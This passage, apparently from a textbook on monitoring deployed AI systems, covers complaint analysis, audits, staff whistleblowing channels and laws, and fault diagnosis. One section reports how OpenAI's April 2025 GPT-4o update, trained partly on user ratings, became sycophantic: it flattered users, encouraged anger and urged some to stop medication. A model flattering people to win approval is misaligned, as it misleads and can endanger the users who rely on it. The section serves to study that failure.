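An organisation can answer every complaint and still miss a pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that this process focuses on individual cases, and that academics found wider problems by analysing the same complaints together.

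*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical linked reports to the results of its investigations. The company makes Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in the patient's chart. Over three months, clinicians left 107 comments. One wrote that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, so they rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart.

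Of the 19 investigation outcomes the paper lists, only six were improvements to the product. Seven were explanations to customers, four were requests for customised output, and two were requests for new features. A form that treats every complaint as a software fault would therefore send many of them to the wrong people.

Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. This suggests that the fixes worked, but these figures are shares of comments rather than error rates, so they would also have shifted this way if dissatisfied clinicians had stopped commenting.

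### Complaints compared with audits

The insurer in the earlier example makes 120 wrong automatic payments a week. Suppose that half of them are too low, that 30% of the underpaid customers complain, and that nobody complains about being paid too much. The insurer then gets 18 complaints a week.

| Invented week | Payments too low | Payments too high | Error rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
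| Usual week | 60 | 60 | 2% | 18 |
| 60 more underpayments | 120 | 60 | 3% | 36 |
| 60 more overpayments | 60 | 120 | 3% | 18 |

With 200 audits a week, the insurer would need about seven weeks to detect a rise in underpayments to 3%. If it investigates whenever it gets 31 or more complaints in a week, it will catch the rise in the first week about four times out of five, with a false alarm only about once in six years. Complaints are faster because they can come from any of the 6,000 payments, while the audits cover only 200.

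The extra overpayments are just as costly under the insurer's value statement, but customers would never complain about them. An insurer that relied on complaints alone would fix only the errors that hurt customers and would keep overpaying.

Complaints can also rise when the system has not changed. If a newspaper article about underpaid claims persuaded 60% of underpaid customers to complain instead of 30%, the insurer would again get 36 complaints a week. Checking the complaints would not explain the rise, because they would all be justified. Only the audits would show that the error rate was still 2%. The insurer therefore needs complaints as an early warning and random audits to measure how common the errors are.

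### Who reports and who stays silent

The 30% in this example is generous. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines written feedback on software that drafts doctors' notes at a large US hospital system. The 470 doctors used it for 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them left 151 comments, nearly a third of the total.

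Dai, Huang and colleagues removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication errors such as wrong names and doses. The next largest, with 67, was about sleep medicine, but it seems to reflect one specialist who commented often. Anyone who read only the totals might have concluded that the software was especially bad at sleep medicine. An organisation should therefore count the people who report a problem as well as the reports.

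The other 415 doctors reported nothing, but their notes may still have contained mistakes, since a doctor can fix a mistake without telling anyone. Asking more often may not help much. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Rao and colleagues list the burden of giving feedback among the barriers to monitoring.

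US reports on medical devices have similar gaps, even though the law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that reporting is optional for doctors and patients. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

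Those two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may be more careful about reporting and the database does not record how often each device is used. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but both indicated that the device was not to blame.

Some of the most important failures of AI would never produce a report. If doctors find a tool useless, they may just ignore it. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case whether the model was wrong. The error is obvious only across a group of patients, as in Babic and colleagues' example of a model that assigns an 80% chance to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease.

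In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared reports with recalls. They searched the US database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 43 had been recalled by August 2024.

| Reports or safety notices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

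Recalls were ten times as common among devices with a report or notice as among devices without one, so the reports contain some information. But about half of the recalled devices had neither. The comparison also doesn't show how much warning the reports gave, because some of the notices may have followed the recall. *From model failure to system harm* similarly concludes that such reports show AI devices are involved in real harm, but can't be used to estimate reliably how often.

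### Finding groups that report harm unusually often

Even with these biases, reports can show that a system harms some people more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system deals with. If people over 70 make 10% of the insurer's claims but 20% of its complaints, they are over-represented in the complaints by a factor of two.

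This factor combines how often the group suffers harm with how readily its members report it:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, again divided by the average. If older customers complain as readily as others, the insurer underpays them twice as often. If they might complain up to 1.25 times as readily, their relative risk is at least 2 / 1.25, or 1.6. The insurer can't learn relative reporting from the complaints alone, so it has to assume a limit or investigate. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but complains half as readily, its share of complaints will look normal and the method won't detect the higher risk.

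Dai, Gradu and colleagues check the shares after every new report, using a version of the betting test described earlier for audits. Each group starts with a $1 stake, which grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks when it comes from another. The stake needed to raise an alarm increases with the number of groups. With 29 groups and a 10% chance of any false alarm, it is $290.

They tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that young men were at higher risk. The test processed the reports in the order they arrived and looked for groups that were over-represented by a factor of more than two. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. This might have been sooner than doctors established the pattern, but the people running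 the test already knew which side effect to look for.

A more difficult trial used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No real reports existed, so Dai, Gradu and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting by refused applicants. They compared the betting test with a quicker test that relies on an approximation. The table shows the average number of reports each test needed to flag a group over-represented by a factor of more than 1.2, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

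| Who reports a refusal | Betting test | Approximate test |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 85 (1.62) |
| Everyone | 519 (1.65) | 69 (1.59) |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 (1.65) | 60 (1.50) |

Both tests found groups that had suffered more harm, even when most reports came from people whom the lender might have had good reason to refuse. The approximate test was less dependable. With a factor of 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with weak finances, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. The betting test needed more reports at higher factors, between about 4,600 and 16,400 at a factor of 1.8.

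With 18 complaints a week, the insurer would take five to eight months to collect the 403 to 638 reports in the table. It could get an answer sooner by testing fewer groups or auditing more payments to a group it already suspects. The method also cannot detect harm that affects every group equally, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same.

### When ratings made ChatGPT too agreeable

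User feedback can also damage a system if the developer trains it to please the people giving the feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Dai, Raji and colleagues report that it also encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

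OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During part of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the ratings, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

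The checks before launch did not stop the update. The standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it shared the training's bias and could not check it independently.

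The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update despite their impressions because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

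Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that OpenAI acted so decisively partly because the fault affected all kinds of users and produced examples funny or alarming enough to share on social media. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable response, perhaps because the problem was harder to fix and each story seemed like an individual case. An organisation that waits for complaints to spread online will tend to hear first about the faults that people find most entertaining to share.

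OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

Some of this has since happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published test results in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but we can't tell from the published scores whether a tester's doubts would be enough to stop a launch.

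## Giving staff a safe way to raise concerns

Employees and contractors often know about a problem before any complaint or measurement reveals it. OpenAI's testers, for example, doubted the GPT-4o update before the public could use it. But speaking up can be riskier for staff than for users. An adjuster who complains about the claims system, unlike a claimant, may annoy the manager who bought it and who also decides on promotions.

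### What staff notice

People who work with a system's output see errors that never reach the records. If an adjuster corrects a misleading summary before deciding a claim, the finished file won't show the error. Staff also know about workarounds. Suppose the insurer's adjusters have learned to type "water" instead of "flood" because the system stalls on "flood". Error rates won't show this, and the data for the next version will be slightly wrong.

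People who build and run a system know how its performance was measured. An engineer may know that the team dropped difficult cases from the test set, or a contractor may know that the safety tests were all in English. Readers can't learn either fact from the published accuracy figure. These staff can also examine a model before release, when it has no outside users to complain. But they rarely meet a claimant, so it helps to check engineers' concerns with adjusters, and vice versa.

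### Faults, disputes and wrongdoing

| Concern | Invented example | Who handles it | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fault | Summaries leave out the date of the accident | Support engineers | A quick repair |
| Dispute over fitness for use | A manager wants to use the system for injury claims, and an adjuster thinks it is too inaccurate | A reviewer outside the team that owns the system | A decision with reasons, and a way to appeal |
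| Wrongdoing | A director tells staff to delete bad audit results | A compliance officer, the board or a regulator | Confidentiality and protection from reprisal |

If every fault went through the whistleblowing channel, small repairs would take weeks and staff would feel they were accusing a colleague. But engineers who received all the reports could close complaints about their own work.

Disputes over whether a system is fit for use are the easiest to overlook, because nobody has broken a rule, there may be no specific fault to repair, and two well-informed people can disagree. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o were like this. A concern can also change from a report of a fault into a complaint about a manager, for example when the manager keeps refusing to log a fault that is costing claimants money. Staff therefore shouldn't have to classify their own concerns. The insurer can give them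 one address, have the recipient sort the reports, and let anyone ask for a different route.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

The standard's control on reporting concerns calls for a process for raising concerns about an organisation's role in an AI system throughout the system's life. Its guidance, in section B.3.3, says the process should offer confidentiality, anonymity or both, and should be open to contractors as well as employees. Qualified people should receive the reports and have the power to investigate and resolve them. They should be able to escalate concerns to management promptly and should respond within a reasonable time. Both they and the people who report should be protected from reprisals. An organisation can use an existing channel. A separate standard, ISO 37002, gives more detail on whistleblowing.

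ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.3*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, also starts its list of features with confidentiality and anonymity. Confidentiality means the recipient knows who reported the concern but keeps the name secret, while anonymity means even the recipient doesn't know. The recipient of an anonymous report can ask follow-up questions only if the channel has an anonymous mailbox. Neither arrangement protects the reporter much if the report describes a test that only four people ran, because others can guess who wrote it.

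The guidance does not specify how many days a response may take or who may stop the system. MANAGE 2.4, a separate outcome in NIST's framework, requires the organisation to assign responsibility for deactivating a system, but the crosswalk to the ISO standard does not link that outcome to the reporting of concerns. An organisation could meet both requirements and still leave the person who receives concerns able to investigate a dangerous system but with no quick way to get it switched off.

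### One concern from submission to closure

Suppose the insurer introduces a Spanish version of its claim form. An adjuster who takes phone calls notices that several people who used it received too little money. The adjuster files a fault report, and the product team postpones the repair to a later release. Two weeks later, the adjuster hears that the claims director has told auditors to leave these claims out of the weekly sample.

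The adjuster now uses the concerns channel. They list 12 claim numbers, separate what they saw from what colleagues said, and warn that claimants are still losing money. The adjuster gets a reference number and a mailbox for anonymous messages.

The insurer's compliance officer acknowledges the report within two working days and first checks whom it accuses. Reports about the system would normally reach the claims director, who owns one of the measures in the monitoring plan. A standing rule should send each report to someone who does not answer to the person it accuses, so a report about the claims director would go to the chair of the board's audit committee. A report about the compliance officer would go straight to the chair, and one about the chair would go to another independent director or an outside investigator. The form should show these routes, because an adjuster who expects the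 claims director to read the report may never send it.

Claimants are losing money every day, so the officer can't wait for the investigation to finish. Under the insurer's plan, the head of claims quality or, outside office hours, the engineer on duty may suspend all or part of the system without asking the manager who benefits from it. The head of claims quality sends all claims on the Spanish form to adjusters that afternoon. Restarting automatic payment for those claims will need written agreement from a second person, and the director has no say in either decision.

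People with this authority need to know how sure they must be before using it. Suppose a different concern suggested that errors across the whole system had jumped from 2% to 10%. Under the value statement, the system is worth $20,000 a week at 2% and loses $76,000 a week at 10%. Stopping it therefore gives up $20,000 a week if the concern is wrong and avoids a $76,000 weekly loss if it is right. The head of claims quality should stop the system even if the concern is probably wrong, as long as the chance that it is right exceeds 20 / (20 + 76), or about 21%.

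This calculation assumes that adjusters can take over the work. In a hospital, switching off a useful warning system could harm patients, so staff need a fallback they have practised before anyone has to decide whether to switch it off.

In the Spanish-form case, an investigator rechecks 100 randomly chosen claims and finds 14 underpayments. The insurer fixes the form and pays the claimants what it owes them. A separate inquiry decides whether the director meant to hide the problem, so the fix does not have to wait for its outcome.

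The officer then tells the adjuster what the insurer found and changed, though not necessarily whether it disciplined the director. The adjuster can ask another reviewer to look again. The officer closes the concern only after a new audit confirms that the repair worked. If the adjuster gave their name, the officer checks after three and six months for an unexplained bad appraisal or change of shifts. The officer can't do this for someone who reports anonymously, which is one reason to offer confidential reporting as well.

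### What US hospitals capture

The best evidence on how often staff report problems comes from medicine. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured cases of harm that its own reviews had found.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers 293 cases of harm to patients discharged in October 2008. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the cases, or an estimated 14%. They had reported two of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability.

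Hospital administrators believed that staff had not realized most of the unreported cases should be reported, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall, a frequent subject of safety campaigns, but only one of 17 cases involving catheters. The administrators said they wanted reports of all harm, yet none of the 34 hospitals interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. The administrators did not mention fear as a reason, but nurses who were afraid may not have told them.

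A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, looked at patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had missed 49% of 266 cases, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. The newer study also counts cases found through other surveillance, and hospitals caught most of the captured cases by reviewing records or monitoring patients, so the results do not show that staff had become more willing to report. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that hospital staff thought they should have captured only 8% of the missed cases, so the hospitals were mostly following the rules by their own definitions.

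Reports often led to no change. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported cases and changed a policy or practice after five. In the later study, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured cases that had enough information to assess, and made improvements after 11. Not every case justifies a change, since some harm is unavoidable.

An AI system's owner should expect staff to overlook faults they have grown used to. An adjuster who corrects ten weak summaries a day may stop thinking of them as faults, as hospital staff seem to have done with catheter infections. The insurer can help by giving staff a short list of what to report, with examples, and a button that attaches the claim to the report.

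The 14% figure cannot be carried over to the insurer, because errors in a claims summary may be easier or harder to notice than harm to a patient. The insurer can measure its own rate. Suppose auditors reread 400 of the week's 4,000 summaries and find serious errors in 20, which suggests about 200 summaries with serious errors in all. If adjusters reported 28 of them, the reporting channel caught 14%. An engineer's doubts about a release can't be checked this way, because there is no record of the doubts that people kept to themselves.

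### Silence and retaliation

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They often feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers or that a working relationship would suffer, and many thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a policy against dismissal addresses only some of the reasons people stay quiet.

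Employees who report wrongdoing do sometimes face retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were public accusations of major fraud, so the risk of reporting a faulty claims form internally is presumably much lower.

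Stubben and Welch (2020) give more encouraging evidence in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US companies and found that companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so this does not prove that the reporting channels prevented trouble, but it does suggest that managers should not treat a lack of reports as a good sign.

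### California's SB 53

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to run a channel much like the one in the ISO guidance. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a large developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must let certain employees report anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not receive that report.

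The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

Luskin (2025) credits the law, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, for its secure channel and for requiring companies to post employees' rights at work. But the special protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

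Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps:

- Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- If no law has been broken, the danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though an employee can also sue for damages.
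- The law does not expressly forbid a company to look for the person behind an anonymous report.

The institute points out that the law protects employees in any role who report a violation, including a developer's false statement about its safety measures. This protection may prove more useful than the provision on catastrophes, because showing that a company broke a published promise is easier than estimating how many people a model might kill. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, so there are no official figures yet on how much staff use the law.

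None of the special provisions would help the insurer's adjuster, who does not work for a developer of the most powerful models. The adjuster would rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a manager or a public authority. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

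### Protection in the European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is broader than SB 53 because it covers contractors, job applicants and former staff at companies of any kind. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it also protects family members, which matters when both partners work in the same industry. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a worker suffers after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

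Workers may go straight to a public authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the sender exchange messages with officials. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

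The directive protects staff only when they report a suspected breach of a law it covers. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems are still postponed, so an employee who thinks a recruitment system has become unreliable may have no breach of the Act to report yet. Other EU laws, such as those on personal data, might still apply.

### Proposals in the US Congress

US federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies' employees. An amendment to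 the annual defence bill contains nearly the same text but also covers contractors. The third proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but think they leave gaps. They argue that the standard suits AI because many of its most serious risks are not illegal. They also note that courts have not interpreted the standard as requiring a catastrophe, so it would protect far more warnings than SB 53's threshold of 50 victims.

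Congress could also weaken existing protection. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would block state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. The effect on employees covered by SB 53 would depend on the final wording.

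### What AI companies promise their staff

Events at OpenAI in 2024 show why written promises matter. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

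OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It describes several ways to report, including an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation. That month, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, and a way to take reports about that officer to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

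Outsiders cannot tell from a policy whether staff trust it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is true, and other employees may become more cautious either way. Companies could give better evidence by publishing how many concerns they received, how long they took to answer, and how many led to a change.

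*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations in November 2026 with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

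In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's article can't show what share of employees have these doubts, because it isn't a survey and satisfied employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. It also doesn't establish whether its sources had tried the internal channels first. But the doubts deserve particular attention because they concern models that the public cannot use. Customers won't complain about a model that a company keeps for its own work, so only the company's staff and any outside testers it invites can report problems with it.

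Their concern is also mostly about whether a system is fit for use, and whistleblower laws handle such disputes badly. Under California's SB 53, an employee could report a specific catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, but the law does not explicitly protect someone who tells a journalist that a release seems unwise.

### When to go outside

Organisations have good reasons to want concerns raised internally. An adjuster's evidence contains claimants' medical records, and an engineer's may describe a security hole that criminals could use before anyone fixes it. If a concern does go outside, a regulator is therefore usually a better first recipient than a newspaper. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not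 guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who report to the state.

Staff can also be wrong. An engineer may not know about a safeguard that another team has added, and an adjuster may have seen an unlucky run of claims. The insurer can afford many such false alarms. Suppose each investigation takes 40 hours and costs $2,000. If a concern reveals a rise in errors from 2% to 3% as soon as it begins, the insurer saves the $84,000 it would otherwise lose before its audits detected the rise. The investigations pay for themselves even if only one concern in 42 is right. The insurer should discipline people for reports they know to be false, but not for honest mistakes, or it will lose useful reports too.

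A false alarm does more harm in public than inside the organisation, because it may frighten people away from a system that helps them, and the organisation can't easily undo the damage. But a purely internal channel fails when the people in charge are the problem, or when they have heard the concern and disagree. The public also can't rely on organisations to report bad news themselves. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured harm events they were required to report to outside authorities.

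Going public with a concern can have an effect that internal reports lack. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that his resignation was a main reason for a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate. The attention does not show that Coxon was right, and few people can afford to resign to be heard.

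The insurer's policy should therefore let staff go to a regulator at any time, without trying the internal channel first. Its confidentiality agreements should state this exception plainly, because an adjuster who has to hire a lawyer to understand the agreement will probably stay silent.

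## Tracing a signal to its cause and choosing a response

An audit, a complaint or an adjuster's warning may show that something is wrong but not what. In the work that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, detection and alerting are mostly automated, but people still do much of the investigation by hand. No source covered a whole system, from incoming data to the business process that uses the output, so the cause of an alarm may be in a part that nobody is monitoring.

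### From alarm to cause

Suppose the invented insurer's audits find 24 wrong payments in 800 (3%) instead of the usual 16 (2%). Staff should first confirm that the system's error rate has risen. If the rate were still 2%, the system would produce 24 or more errors less than 4% of the time, but the audit may have changed, for example because a new adjuster is stricter. To check for this, a second adjuster can review the 24 payments, mixed with some that passed, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

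The insurer then contains the harm before anyone knows the cause. Under its monitoring plan, at a 3% error rate it automatically pays only the safest claims. An engineer saves the logs, the settings and the model's inputs before anyone changes anything else, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

Next, the engineer runs the 24 claims through a copy of the system to try to reproduce the fault. The copy makes the same mistakes. If it had handled the claims correctly, the fault might have occurred only on certain servers or under heavy load. For 13 of the claims, the model received a count of zero for the customer's earlier claims, although the original records list several. When the engineer enters the true numbers, the model sends most of the 13 to an adjuster, so the model still works but is receiving wrong data.

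The error rate can't show exactly when the trouble began, because the insurer audits only 200 payments a week. But the insurer stores every input, and the share of payments with a recorded zero jumped from 67% to 83% overnight on 3 March. Comparing inputs with a baseline is a good way to date a change, though a poor way to find out whether it does harm. The insurer's change log shows that the policy team moved some customers to a new database that night, and their claims histories did not copy across.

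The log must include experiments, temporary workarounds, and changes by other teams and suppliers, since the model's own team would never have recorded this change. A busy company changes many things in a week, so a matching date does not prove the cause. To test it, the engineer reconnects the copy to the old database and checks that the errors disappear. Similar swaps can isolate faults in other parts of the system.

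| Layer | Test | Invented fault that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replace the stored inputs with values from the original records | Missing claims histories |
| Model | Run the same inputs through the previous model | A retrained model underrates fraud in phone claims |
| Prompt | Remove one instruction at a time | A length limit makes the assistant leave out an exclusion |
| Software | Run the previous release of the surrounding code | The code rounds a payment limit upwards |
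| Servers | Compare results from each group of servers | One group has the wrong settings |
| Workflow | Watch adjusters handle referred claims | Staff approve claims in bulk at the end of a shift |

If a swap removes only some of the errors, the system probably has more than one fault.

### Why retraining won't fix a broken feed

Retraining on recent data would make the insurer's problem harder to fix, though it is a tempting response to falling accuracy, especially if the organisation has automated it.

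Of the 6,000 automatic payments a week, 4,000 normally go to customers with no earlier claims, and 1% of these are wrong. The other 2,000 go to customers with earlier claims, and 4% of these are wrong. Together they make up the usual 120 errors. The broken feed gives a false zero to 1,000 of the customers with earlier claims. The model is less careful with them, so their error rate rises from 4% to 10%. That adds 60 errors and brings the total to 180, or 3%. (For simplicity, the number of payments stays the same.)

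A model retrained on 5,000 payments with a recorded zero, of which 140 were wrong, would assign a 2.8% risk to every zero. That is almost three times the true risk for customers with a genuine zero, so the system would send more honest claims to adjusters. For customers with a false zero, it is less than a third of the true risk. After the policy team repaired the feed, the model would still overestimate the risk of every genuine zero, and the insurer would have to retrain it again.

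Naveed and colleagues warn that errors in data preparation can spread unnoticed to working models, and retraining makes such an error part of the model. Retraining works better when the data is correct but its meaning has changed, for example because fraudsters have adopted a new method.

### Choosing a response

The insurer can leave the fault alone, restrict the system, repair the fault, roll back to an earlier version or switch the system off. It can use its value statement to compare the options available until a repair is ready.

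| Invented option | Net value a week |
|---|---|
| Leave the system running as it is | $8,000 |
| Send the 1,000 affected claims to adjusters | $19,700 |
| Switch off automatic payment | $0 |

The restriction costs almost nothing because the affected payments save only $8,333 of adjusters' time but cause $20,000 of errors. The engineers can take a week to make the repair while the restriction is in place.

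Rolling back the model wouldn't help, since the model hasn't changed. Rollback works best when a recent change is the likely cause, and engineers can then use it before they understand the fault. Switching the system off makes sense when errors are dangerous and nobody can confine them to a particular group of cases. Leaving a small fault alone can also be reasonable. If a fault costs $50 a week and the repair costs $20,000, the repair takes nearly eight years to pay for itself. But the insurer should check that the harm doesn't all fall on the same claimants, and set a date to review the fault.

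### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Diagnosis is harder when several faults overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that reduced the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Symptoms | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse replies, mainly from Sonnet 4 | 4 September, after 30 days |
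| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | 2 September, after 8 days |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 or 26 August | Intermittently worse replies | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

At first, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more to be misrouted, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad replies while others noticed nothing. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, and it had still not reached Amazon's cloud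 service when the postmortem appeared.

Engineers exposed the word-selection fault in August 2025 when they removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 for an error that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, and they believed they had now fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there.

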